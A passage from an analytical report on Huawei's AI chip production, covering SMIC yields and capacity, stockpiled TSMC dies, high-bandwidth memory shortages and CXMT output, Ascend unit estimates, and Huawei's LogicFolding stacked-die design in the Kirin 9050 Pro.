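The higher figures may include partly working dies, which is how CSIS explains the Financial Times number. If Huawei could use dies with one defect in a particular half of their area, a 20% yield would become 36%. But CSIS says Huawei's customers had little interest in degraded chips at the time.

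Huawei and SMIC haven't disclosed a yield for the 950. The 2026 Tom's Hardware article *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports only that SMIC's 7 nm-class process provides substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC's equivalents. Another Tom's Hardware article indicates that four out of five dies SMIC makes for Cambricon miss their targets. These include dies that work but need too much voltage or run too slowly, a kind of failure the simple model doesn't cover.

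Nvidia built a very profitable business on large dies with yields far below the 70% threshold for commercial viability given in Potkin's article on advanced chips. If a wafer costs $15,000 and has 16 working dies, the two dies in a 910C cost about $1,900, less than a tenth of the assumed price of a 950DT. Low yields hurt supply more than profitability. Potkin reports that ByteDance ordered more than 100,000 910Bs in 2024 and had received fewer than 30,000 by July.

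### Eight months per chip

An Ascend processor takes about eight months to make, from wafer start to finished package, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware. TSMC needs about three months for similar processes. A wafer that SMIC starts in December 2026 would therefore yield finished chips in August 2027.

The long production cycle also slows improvements in yield. Engineers who wait for finished chips before making their next change can complete one and a half rounds of changes a year, compared with four at TSMC's pace. They also test wafers during production, so the difference in learning speed is probably smaller. But if they discover a fault only in finished chips, eight months of production may have it.

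### SMIC's advanced capacity

In early 2025, SMIC could process about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, all at a Shanghai factory called SN2, according to CSIS. It had enough lithography machines for 85,000 wafers a month at SN2 and its sister factory SN1, which concentrated on 14 nm. But it lacked American equipment for etching, depositing films and inspecting wafers.

CSIS's sources said that SMIC then obtained such equipment from two other Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, and from a Huawei factory in Dongguan. The two companies had told American suppliers that they would use it only for chips less advanced than 14 nm. SMIC expected to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. Better inspection helps engineers find the causes of defects, so this equipment could raise yield as well as capacity.

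Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. They project 80,000 in 2027, which they call conservative. Tom's Hardware reports a goal of 100,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nm within two years, and 500,000 by 2030.

The same article gives only 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month at 22 nm and below in 2025, and 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026. These ranges include SMIC's 14 nm production, so they leave less for 7 nm than Patel and colleagues estimate. SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 may therefore be well below 60,000 wafers a month.

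Even so, Huawei's AI chips need relatively few wafers. Each Ascend 950 contains two dies, so if a quarter of the packages fail, Huawei needs about 2.7 million working dies to make a million chips a year. At 50 working dies per wafer, that takes roughly 4,400 wafers a month, or about 7% of 60,000. At ten per wafer, it would take about 22,000 wafers a month.

Phones probably take more wafers. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 mm², according to Ahmad and Wagner, so a wafer holds about as many 9030s as 9020s. At 321 working dies per wafer, making chips for 10 million phones a year requires about 2,600 wafers a month. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, and 40 million would need about 10,400 wafers a month.

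Manufacturing capacity is still scarce across the industry. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider this a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design ability. Much of the capacity may also be unsuitable for the 950, which needs the N+3 process. After Cambricon's results for the first three quarters of 2025, TrendForce described N+2 as China's most stable advanced process, with the best yields. Huawei, which gets priority at SMIC, is limited more by memory than by manufacturing capacity.

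Other Chinese phone makers' access to TSMC became less certain in November 2026, when TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese chip designers (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). The pause followed a new US rule under which a foundry can no longer rely on a customer's own specifications to judge a chip's performance. If the pause lasts and covers phone processors, more phone makers will want SMIC's wafers.

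### The dies that TSMC made

According to a Bloomberg report reposted as *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, Huawei got its stock of TSMC-made 910B dies through Sophgo, which has links to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain and did not disclose that it would resell the dies to Huawei. TSMC was allowed to supply Sophgo.

The arrangement ended after TechInsights and TSMC discovered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. TSMC told the US Commerce Department about the die found in a 910B. Washington then ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, Potkin reports, and later imposed sanctions on Sophgo.

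Estimates of the stock of TSMC-made dies grew as more evidence came out. In autumn 2024, SemiAnalysis reported thousands of wafers, a volume it considered low compared with SMIC's production of the 910B. A few months later, government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million dies. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million.

Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers allows a rough check of these figures. If each cost $10,000, that would be 50,000 wafers, with room for four million dies. About half of those dies would have to work to reach CSIS's figure, and nearly three-quarters to reach Patel and colleagues' figure. Both yields are plausible for a process that TSMC had been running since 2018. At 16 working dies per wafer, SMIC would have needed about 180,000 wafers to make 2.9 million dies, which is three months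 of its entire estimated advanced capacity in 2026.

Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found TSMC-made dies in teardowns of multiple samples of Huawei's 910C. TSMC replied that the die matched one that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024 and was not a newer product, according to Notebookcheck. The finding is therefore consistent with an old stockpile and doesn't show that TSMC was still supplying Huawei. The samples are also too few to show what share of 910Cs contained TSMC dies.

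Patel and colleagues expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026, while in Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses it up sometime that year. Both dates depend on how many SMIC dies Huawei used earlier. If a quarter of the packages failed, the Ascends that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 would have used 2.7 to 2.9 million dies, almost as many as the whole TSMC stock. So if a substantial number of TSMC dies were left for 2026, SMIC must already have supplied a similar number.

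## High-bandwidth memory as the limit on output

An Ascend 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and China made very few of them before 2026. Huawei got through 2025 on a stockpile from South Korea that is now running out. CXMT, China's main memory manufacturer, is trying to replace the stockpile, but most of the advanced stacks it makes still fail.

### From memory wafer to stack

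HBM begins as wafers of ordinary DRAM. The manufacturer etches thousands of narrow holes into each wafer, lines them, and fills them with copper. These copper columns, called through-silicon vias, carry signals and power from one die to the next. The manufacturer then glues the wafer to a stiff carrier and grinds the back of the wafer until it is about 50 micrometres thick, which exposes the far ends of the columns. It saws the wafer into dies, stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die, and joins the layers with tiny solder bumps. An HBM3 stack exchanges data with the processor over 1,024 wires, while a standard server memory module uses 64.

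One bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer of a twelve-die stack has a 97% chance of working, 69% of stacks work. At 90% per layer, only 28% do. A small weakness in drilling, thinning or bonding therefore wastes a lot of good memory.

US export controls cover these steps unevenly. Epoch AI lists the machines that fill the holes as controlled, but finds few or no limits on grinding, sawing and temporary bonding. The US also restricts the newest stacking machines, though Patel and colleagues think older ones can do the job more slowly at little extra cost. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are developing the drilling and stacking steps too, so controls on CXMT alone would leave them free to do that work.

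### Why answers need bandwidth and prompts need arithmetic

A language model with 100 billion parameters of one byte each fills 100 GB. Processing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations per parameter, or 200 billion in all. An Ascend 950DT can do 1,000 trillion operations a second, so the arithmetic takes 0.2 milliseconds, but reading the parameters from memory takes 25 milliseconds. When the chip writes an answer for a single user, it must read all the parameters again for every token, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

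When processing a prompt, the chip has all the tokens at the start, so it can read each parameter once and apply it to every token. A prompt of 2,000 tokens takes 400 milliseconds of arithmetic and 25 milliseconds of reading parameters. On the 950PR, the version with slower memory, the reading takes 62 milliseconds. The chip can do most of that reading while it calculates, so the slower memory adds very little time.

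Operators can keep the arithmetic units busier by generating answers for many users at once, because the chip then reads the parameters once for all of them. On the 950DT, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading when there are about 125 users. But the chip also has to store and reread each conversation's intermediate results, known as the KV cache. With 100 GB of parameters in its 144 GB of memory, the 950DT has room for about 350 MB of cache per user. The 950PR would need about 310 users to reach the same balance, and would have room for only 90 MB each.

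Slow memory also hampers training. Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. These attempts require generating a great deal of text, so Patel and colleagues consider the cheaper kinds of memory unsuitable for training leading models.

### Thirteen million foreign stacks

Washington announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. News of the coming restrictions had circulated for months, which gave buyers time to prepare. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in December alone. Samsung had sold little HBM to Western accelerator makers, so it had plenty to offer. They put Samsung's direct deliveries at 11.4 million stacks and China's total at 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

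Epoch AI uses the same total and assumes that 80% of it, or 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei. It estimates that Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight from late 2024 to the end of 2025. If one package in five failed, this used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use them all in 2026.

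Some foreign memory still enters China illegally. Epoch AI estimates that there is enough for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 950DTs in 2026, but calls this estimate highly speculative. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Huawei has asked some buyers of its next chip, the 960DT, to find their own memory. A Shenzhen broker put the price of one HBM3E unit at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with the export rules.

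Huawei now asks more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). That is nearly twice the price that Epoch AI assumed. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in the 96 GB version of the chip would cost $16,000 on the grey market, over 40% of the card's price.

Huawei's rivals must be using foreign or older memory too. Huawei probably leaves enough of CXMT's HBM for only about 62,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, but Reuters reports that Iluvatar CoreX, one of the smaller Chinese designers, is shipping 100,000 processors to ByteDance this year.

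### CXMT and XMC

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 10% of global revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron dominate HBM. In August, Reuters' *China’s CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026) relayed a report that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation that currently brings in most HBM revenue. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this risk production, meaning early runs on a process that engineers have not fully qualified, and suggests mass production could follow in 2027.

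The clearest account of CXMT's difficulties is Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (late October 2026). Two people familiar with the plans put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One of them expected limited production to begin within two months. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, and it will probably cost more than foreign HBM3E. A company with a choice of suppliers would not buy it, but CXMT is going ahead because Chinese chip designers cannot get enough advanced memory elsewhere.

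Epoch AI bases its forecasts of Chinese supply on SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM. These rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Turning a wafer into a finished accelerator takes about five months, so much of the increase in 2026 will reach customers only in 2027. Much less is known about XMC, and Epoch AI assumes that it produces a tenth as much as CXMT.

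On these assumptions, Epoch AI calculates that the two companies can supply 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, which would require 960,000 stacks at four per chip. If CXMT's allocation rose steadily, roughly 90,000 wafers would have been available for Huawei's 2026 chips, or about 11 usable stacks per wafer. A wafer with around 500 memory dies could provide 40 to 60 stacks if everything worked. Epoch AI's estimate therefore implies an overall yield of roughly 18% to 26%, close to what Reuters' sources later described.

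Forecasts for 2030 are much further apart. Patel and colleagues expect CXMT's total DRAM capacity to grow from 257,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 490,000 in 2030. Epoch AI follows other analysts who expect it to triple. CXMT could also raise the share it devotes to HBM from 9% to more than 30%. A 30% share would mean about 150,000 HBM wafers a month on the lower forecast, while Epoch AI considers 300,000 reasonable. Its most optimistic scenario for all Chinese makers, including SwaySure and another DRAM company, JHICC, is 600,000. CXMT would need a lot of new equipment to reach any of these levels. As of September 2025, it had not installed the machines to convert its ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, according to Patel and colleagues.

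### Two memories for the Ascend 950

Huawei designed the Ascend 950 so that only some of the chips need the scarcest memory. The 950PR, whose memory transfers 1.6 terabytes per second, processes prompts and runs recommendation systems. The 950DT, at 4 terabytes per second, generates answers and trains models. A data centre can use both chips together. The 950PR processes a user's prompt and passes its intermediate results to a 950DT, which generates the answer.

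Huawei calls both memories "proprietary HBMs" and has named them HiBL 1.0 (for the 950PR) and HiZQ 2.0 (for the 950DT). *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) noted that Huawei had not disclosed how it makes or packages the memory. Reuters reports that Huawei still had not done so a year later.

Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory isn't HBM in the usual sense. Its main physical evidence is a purported image of the chip, which has two compute dies in the middle and what look like input/output dies beside them. The large modules above and below seem too far away to be HBM, whose thousands of wires have to be very short. Epoch AI suggests these modules are LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones and laptops, or a custom design with similar properties.

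The timing supports this. Huawei began mass production of the 950PR in early 2026, when CXMT made a lot of LPDDR but hardly any HBM. LPDDR could also reach the published speed of 1.6 terabytes per second. At 8.5 billion bits per second per wire, that would take about 1,500 data wires, which is a lot but far fewer than the 4,096 in four HBM3 stacks. Still, nobody has published a teardown that identifies the memory, and the image could be wrong.

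Less is known about the 950DT's memory, but its published speed narrows the possibilities. Epoch AI says the 96 GB version has four memory sites, so each stack must deliver about 1 TB/s. Standard HBM3 reaches about 0.8 TB/s and HBM3E about 1.2 TB/s. If CXMT's HBM3E performs more like HBM3, it may fall short of Huawei's published figure unless Huawei selects the fastest stacks or lowers the specification.

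Huawei may reveal more about its own HBM design in February 2027, when it is due to present a paper at ISSCC, a leading chip conference, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). Huawei would still need a way to manufacture the stacks, and would depend on a company like CXMT for the memory dies.

### How many Ascends Huawei makes

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Later estimates are about four times as high.

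| Year | Source | Ascend units | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Kessler | At most 200,000 | Production capability, method unpublished |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Shipments, including chips with foreign dies and memory |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 800,000 | Production from all sources |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 | Forecast from September 2025, with Chinese HBM only |
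| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Production with every kind of memory |

Kessler may have left out chips that used TSMC-made dies and stockpiled memory. Patel and colleagues consider the 200,000 figure far too low. Huawei's own count of its 910C clusters in September 2026, which implies at least 384,000 chips if the clusters are full, also suggests a higher number, but it isn't conclusive because Huawei could have made many of those chips in 2026. The two estimates of about 800,000 do not strongly confirm each other, because Epoch AI takes some of its main inputs from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues work.

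The two forecasts for 2026 differ widely overall, but their estimates for Chinese HBM are fairly close. Patel and colleagues thought it would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI thinks it will be enough for 240,000 950DTs. Most of the overall difference comes from memory that the earlier forecast left out.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026, Epoch AI's median |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably LPDDR, which CXMT could supply | 750,000 |
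| 910C | Rest of the foreign stockpile, helped by illicit supply in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Illicit HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report, which Epoch AI cites, that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units. But half of Epoch AI's total, the figure for the 950PR, also comes from the press, in this case a Tom's Hardware article about Huawei's plans. Both articles may be based on the same targets, which Huawei could miss.

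The 950DT figure is the most doubtful. Huawei scheduled the chip for the fourth quarter, and the first cluster to use it started up only in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The project cost 1 billion yuan, which would buy at most 4,000 cards at the current price. CXMT's limited production of HBM3E was also not due to start until around the end of the year. Huawei could have 320,000 950DTs by then if CXMT had been making HBM3 in volume for months, but neither company has said that it was. Without any 950DTs, Epoch AI's total for 2026 would be about 1.2 million.

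### Testing the claim that memory is the limit

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei had enough logic dies for about 1.18 million Ascends in 2025 but made roughly 370,000 fewer because it lacked memory. They also point out that Chinese trade negotiators asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or on access to TSMC. Beijing may have had other motives, but the request would be odd if logic dies were scarcer than memory. CXMT's decision to produce HBM3E at such a low yield is further evidence that its customers are desperate for memory.

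The 950PR's price is harder to explain. If the chip uses LPDDR, a shortage of HBM can't directly limit its production. Yet its price rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 by September. If Huawei had spare logic dies and enough LPDDR, it could profitably have made more. Reuters' sources blame the cost of HBM for the price increases across Huawei's range, which doesn't fit Epoch AI's view of this chip. Ordinary DRAM may have become more expensive too, or Huawei may lack dies from SMIC's N+3 process or the capacity to package them. Huawei could also be charging what buyers will pay now that its other chips are scarce.

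SMIC's figures are also consistent with a shortage of logic dies. Each Ascend 950 uses two dies. If a quarter of the packages fail, making a million working chips a year would take about 4,400 wafers a month with 50 working dies per wafer, or about 22,000 with ten. SMIC has not said how much of its advanced capacity can run N+3. The argument that memory limits output is therefore strong for the 910C and 950DT, but much weaker for the total number of Ascends.

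Logic could become the main limit around 2028, as the supply of Chinese HBM grows. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, Huawei would get about 75,000 HBM wafers a month from CXMT and XMC by the end of that year. The table shows how many 288 GB chips that memory could equip, and how many SMIC wafers those chips would require. It assumes each chip has twelve 24 GB stacks. It also assumes four logic dies the size of the 950's, because the 960DT has to double the 950's speed on what is probably the same process. It ignores packaging losses.

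| | HBM yield as in 2026 | HBM yield near SK Hynix's |
|---|---|---|
| Usable stacks per memory wafer | 11 | 30 |
| Chips a year | 825,000 | 2.25 million |
| SMIC wafers a month, with 50 working dies each | 5,500 | 15,000 |
| SMIC wafers a month, with 10 working dies each | 27,500 | 75,000 |

In the last case, Ascend chips would take nearly all of the 80,000 advanced wafers a month that Patel and colleagues project for SMIC in 2027, leaving almost none for phone chips or other designers. If each wafer yielded 50 working dies, SMIC could easily supply enough logic dies, and memory would still limit output.

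Epoch AI notes that Huawei could also stretch its HBM supply by designing chips with less memory per unit of computing power, though this would use more of SMIC's wafers. Each 960DT needs three times as much HBM as a 96 GB 950DT, so that design doesn't save memory. The 960PR has only a quarter of the 960DT's memory bandwidth. Huawei hasn't said what kind of memory the 960PR will use, but choosing LPDDR again would suggest that the company expects HBM to stay scarce well into 2027.

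## Stacking circuits to gain density on an older node

SMIC's next process, N+4, will probably pack transistors only about 20% more densely than N+3. Huawei is therefore stacking and bonding two layers of circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding. The first product to use it, the Kirin 9050 Pro phone chip, came out in September 2026. Huawei plans to bring the method to its Ascend AI chips around 2030.

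### Shorter wires instead of smaller transistors

He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, set out the reasoning in her May 2026 paper on "tau scaling". The Greek letter tau (τ) stands for the time a signal or task takes. She argues that smaller transistors were useful mainly because they made chips faster, so engineers should value any change that saves time, whether in a transistor, a circuit, a chip or a whole data centre.

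In a circuit, much of that time goes into wires. To send a signal, a transistor has to charge the wire. The wire's resistance limits the current, and its capacitance determines how much charge it needs. Both grow with length, so the delay grows with the square of the length:

delay ≈ ½ × r × c × L²

Here r and c are the resistance and capacitance per unit of length, and L is the length. Halving a wire's length cuts its delay to a quarter, even if the transistors stay the same size. Designers usually break up long wires with buffers, which are small amplifiers that refresh the signal. The delay then grows only in proportion to the length, but the buffers use area and power.

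Folding a circuit into two layers replaces some long horizontal wires with vertical connections a few micrometres long. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026) reports that folding shortened wires by 20% in typical processor cores and by up to 70% on some critical paths, the slow routes that limit the clock speed. In one block, the number of buffers distributing the clock signal fell from 43,600 to 19,000.

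Huawei presents tau scaling as a successor to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. But the May paper gives a different rate of improvement for each use, based on Huawei's own experience, from 1.3 times a year for phones to as much as ten times for AI systems. Tau scaling is therefore more of a design goal than a law. In an interview for LaPedus's *Foundryecosystem Report*, Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights saw little new in the principle but a real difference in the execution, because Western companies mostly stack chips designed as flat units, while Huawei plans the critical paths in three dimensions from the start.

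### How to make a folded chip

1. Partition the circuit. Designers look for the slowest wires and move the circuits at one end to a second layer, directly above or below the other end. Standard design software plans a single flat layer, so Huawei has written preliminary tools of its own. Ahmad and Wagner report that researchers at Peking University have a prototype too.
2. Make two wafers. The foundry makes each layer separately and can use a different process for each. Transistors on different wafers vary more than those on the same wafer, which can upset the timing between layers. Huawei adjusts the clock signals after manufacture, which by its account adds more than 5% to the chip's performance.
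3. Bond copper to copper. The foundry polishes both wafers flat, aligns them face to face, presses them together and heats them. The glass-like oxide surfaces fuse, and the copper pads expand until they join. Engineers call this hybrid bonding.
4. Deliver power. Copper columns like those in HBM bring power and outside signals up through the lower die. The Chinese reviewer Geekerwan had a lab slice open a 9050 Pro and counted about 80,000 columns, according to Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. The empty space that designers must leave around them takes up about 8% of the lower die.
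5. Remove heat. Heat from the lower layer has to escape through the upper one. Designers put the hottest circuits where heat escapes most easily and avoid placing one hot spot above another. The lower layer still runs a few degrees warmer, according to He.

The pads must be very close together, or signals have to travel sideways to reach one. In the 9050 Pro they are 1.5 micrometres apart, compared with about 10 in some of the most advanced commercial logic chips. At that spacing in both directions, a 121 mm² die would fit about 54 million pads, which agrees with Huawei's count of more than 50 million. Only 10% to 15% of the pads carry signals.

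The chip's uppermost wires are 720 nm apart, and the pads that connect to them are spaced about twice as far apart. Huawei considers a ratio below three workable and a ratio of one ideal. Its 2027 chip, which already exists as test silicon, has pads 1 micrometre apart, and the company expects to reduce the spacing to 720 nm within three years.

### What Huawei claims for the Kirin 9050 Pro

The chip first appeared in the Mate XT 2, a tri-fold phone that Huawei launched on 7 September 2026, according to TechNode (2026). The figures below come from Huawei, except for the die sizes.

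| | Kirin 9030 Pro (flat) | Kirin 9050 Pro (folded) |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² of footprint | 155 million | 238 million |
| Top clock speed | 2.75 GHz | 3.1 GHz |
| Power of the fastest core at equal performance | 100% | 59% |
| Peak speed of the AI unit (trillion operations per second) | 29 | 70 |
| Silicon | One die of about 140 mm² | Two dies of about 121 mm² each |

The 13% increase in clock speed shortens each cycle from 364 to 323 picoseconds, so Huawei had to cut about 41 picoseconds from the slowest path. The May paper describes Huawei's 41% figure for the fastest core as a gain in power efficiency, as does Huawei's November summary in 凤凰网科技's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026). The English abstract of He's revised July version instead describes it as 41% less power at equal performance, which would mean 69% more work per watt. Her September measurements support the July description.

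The density figure counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one, so the higher density comes from using more silicon. Per square millimetre of silicon, the 9050 Pro has about 119 million transistors by Huawei's formula, 23% fewer than its single-layer predecessor.

By the stricter Bohr metric, the folded chip would reach about 175 million transistors per mm² of footprint, compared with 224 million in a single layer of TSMC's N3P process. Counting stacked layers also raises competitors' figures. Ahmad and Wagner calculate 460 million for AMD's MI450X accelerator, which stacks a 2 nm die on a 3 nm one.

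Huawei (2026) aims for a density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process by 2031. In its roadmap, density rises slowly to 292 million in 2030 and then jumps to 400 million. Two complete layers of N+3 could hold at most about 310 million by Huawei's formula, so reaching 400 million requires a third layer, a denser process or both.

### Folded logic or stacked cache

Photographs of the two dies show that the chip stacks mostly logic on memory. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports that the analysis firm Kurnal Insights found two dies of identical size, 11.13 by 10.84 mm. One does most of the computing, while the other holds mainly cache, which is fast memory close to the processor, along with input and output circuits. Analysts think SMIC makes the computing die on N+3 and the cache die on the older N+2, though neither SMIC nor Huawei has confirmed this.

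This resembles AMD's 3D V-Cache, which adds a die of extra cache to a processor, so Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, asks how much logic Huawei has really stacked. But unlike AMD's processors, Huawei's cores need both dies to work. In the 9050 Pro's fastest core, most of the execution units are on the upper die and the two levels of cache closest to them are on the lower one. Bùi reports that the graphics, camera, AI and modem blocks also span both dies.

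Huawei's explanation is consistent with this. Xu Songyu, who manages its phone chips, described the route between a core and its nearest caches as a typical critical path and said the company had folded it, according to 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？*. The May paper defines LogicFolding more ambitiously, as spreading the logic gates of a single path over several layers, but says Huawei applied it only to selected paths in this chip.

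The 9050 Pro therefore folds its cores more finely than 3D V-Cache does, but there is little evidence that it stacks two dense layers of logic. Memory is much easier to stack with logic because it runs cooler and has spare rows to cover defects. It also loses less from the older N+2 process, since cache does not need the fastest transistors. Huawei has not yet shown that it can stack two layers of arithmetic circuits, which run hotter than memory.

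### Power, heat and phone tests

Most of the reported power savings come from lower voltage. The energy a circuit needs for a task grows with its capacitance and the square of its voltage. The AI unit does the same work as its predecessor at 0.55 volts instead of 0.85, which alone would cut power by 58%, and Huawei measured a 66% reduction. For the fastest core, TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* gives a drop from 1.1 to 0.9 volts, which accounts for 33 percentage points of the 41% power reduction.

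Folding helps lower the voltage because shorter wires let the transistors switch more slowly. In the AI unit, however, Huawei also replaced one large and two small cores with four large ones, and more cores can do the same work at a lower clock speed and voltage even in a flat chip. Part of the AI unit's gain therefore comes from the extra silicon rather than the shorter wires, although a flat chip would need a bigger die to fit the added cores.

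Critics expected a stack of active circuits to overheat, and He replies that power per square millimetre fell by 73% in the AI unit. Since total power fell by only 66%, the unit's footprint must have grown by about a quarter, which spread the heat. The signal processor uses 25% less power on a footprint 40% smaller, so its power density rose by 24%. When Huawei ran the AI, graphics and main processor cores at full speed, all of them had higher power density than their predecessors. The chip stays cool because Huawei used much of its advantage to lower power.

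The reported gain also depends on the test. He reports that the graphics unit used 58% less power on the most demanding frame of one game, while Huawei's November summary lists a 45% efficiency gain. The "42%" in the launch publicity refers to overall phone performance compared with the two-year-old Kirin 9020, according to TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026).

Independent tests of the unstacked Kirin 9030 Pro give a baseline for judging the new 9050 Pro. Notebookcheck's *Tensor G5 and G6 trail rivals on performance per watt, testing shows* reports that Geekerwan found the 9030 Pro about as efficient as Google's Tensor G5 and G6, which TSMC makes at 3 nm, but less efficient than Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite and Apple's phone chips. In one graphics test cited by Ahmad and Wagner, the latest Snapdragon and MediaTek chips were 2.4 to 2.6 times as fast as the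 9030 Pro. If Huawei's claimed 42% gain in graphics speed carries over to that test, those chips would be 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as the 9050 Pro. IT之家 reports that the research firm Bernstein puts Huawei about three years behind Apple in phone chips, compared with four for the previous generation.

Manufacturing yield is harder to judge. Huawei sells the 9050 Pro only in its most expensive phones, which IT之家 takes as a sign that few of the packaged chips may work. But phone makers also reserve their best chips for expensive models when supply is good. Xu said only that Huawei would work with its partners to raise the yield.

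### Why AI chips have to wait

Huawei bonds whole wafers because this aligns the pads more accurately than placing one die at a time. But each die is then bonded to the one opposite it, even if one of them is faulty. The simple yield model shows why this hurts large dies most. The table assumes, as before, that 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, and leaves out spare circuits and bonding failures.

| Two wafers of | Good pairs if the factory could match working dies | Good stacks from bonding whole wafers |
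|---|---|---|
| 121 mm² phone dies | 383 | 280 |
| 400 mm² Ascend dies | 50 | 18 |

Bonding whole wafers loses about a quarter of the phone chips but nearly two-thirds of the AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that with dies of 800 mm², only about 1% of stacks would work. Testing the dies first and bonding only the working ones, one by one, would avoid most of this loss. He considers the placement of individual dies too inaccurate for LogicFolding, but LaPedus reports that the French research institute CEA-Leti has demonstrated it on a test device with pads only 1 micrometre apart.

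Heat is also a bigger problem in accelerators. A phone chip draws about 10 watts, or 8 watts per square centimetre in the 9050 Pro. An accelerator with 800 mm² of logic that draws 500 watts produces about 63 watts per square centimetre, and folding it into half the area would double that. At about 1 volt it also needs 500 amperes, and the upper layer's share of this current would have to pass through the lower one. Lower voltage would help, and the phone's AI unit suggests that the parallel arithmetic in an Ascend could benefit a great deal from it. But data-centre operators who are short of chips will want to run them at full speed, and the phone chip's power density rose when it ran at full speed.

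Another reason for Huawei to stack AI chips is to supply them with more data and power. Today, memory sits beside the logic die and connects through its edges. Doubling the length of each side gives a die four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge for data. Folding the logic into two layers would require still more data through the same edge. The May paper therefore proposes bonding memory to the face of the logic die and bringing in power from the back, so that the data and power connections can both grow with the die's area.

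TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* confirms that the July version still schedules the first folded AI chip, the Ascend 990, for around 2030. By then Huawei will have had several more generations of phone chips to practise on. But stacking can compensate for an older process only until companies with newer processes stack too, and Nvidia will reportedly stack logic in its Feynman generation in 2028, using TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch AI estimates that this would give Feynman more than 500 million transistors per mm² of footprint, compared with 137 million for the flat Ascend 970 due the same year.

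### Which bonding tools China can import

Hybrid bonding suits Huawei partly because export controls cover few of the machines. The table shows Epoch AI's assessment.

| Equipment | Main foreign suppliers | Under export controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Bonders that join whole wafers | EV Group | No |
| Bonders that place single dies on a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Temporary bonding and alignment | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
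| Alignment measurement and inspection | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |
| Etching holes for the copper columns | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's machines only |
| Filling the holes with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |

Epoch AI also classifies the machines that polish wafers before bonding as uncontrolled. That classification applies to the type of machine, but American suppliers still need a licence to sell any machine to Huawei.

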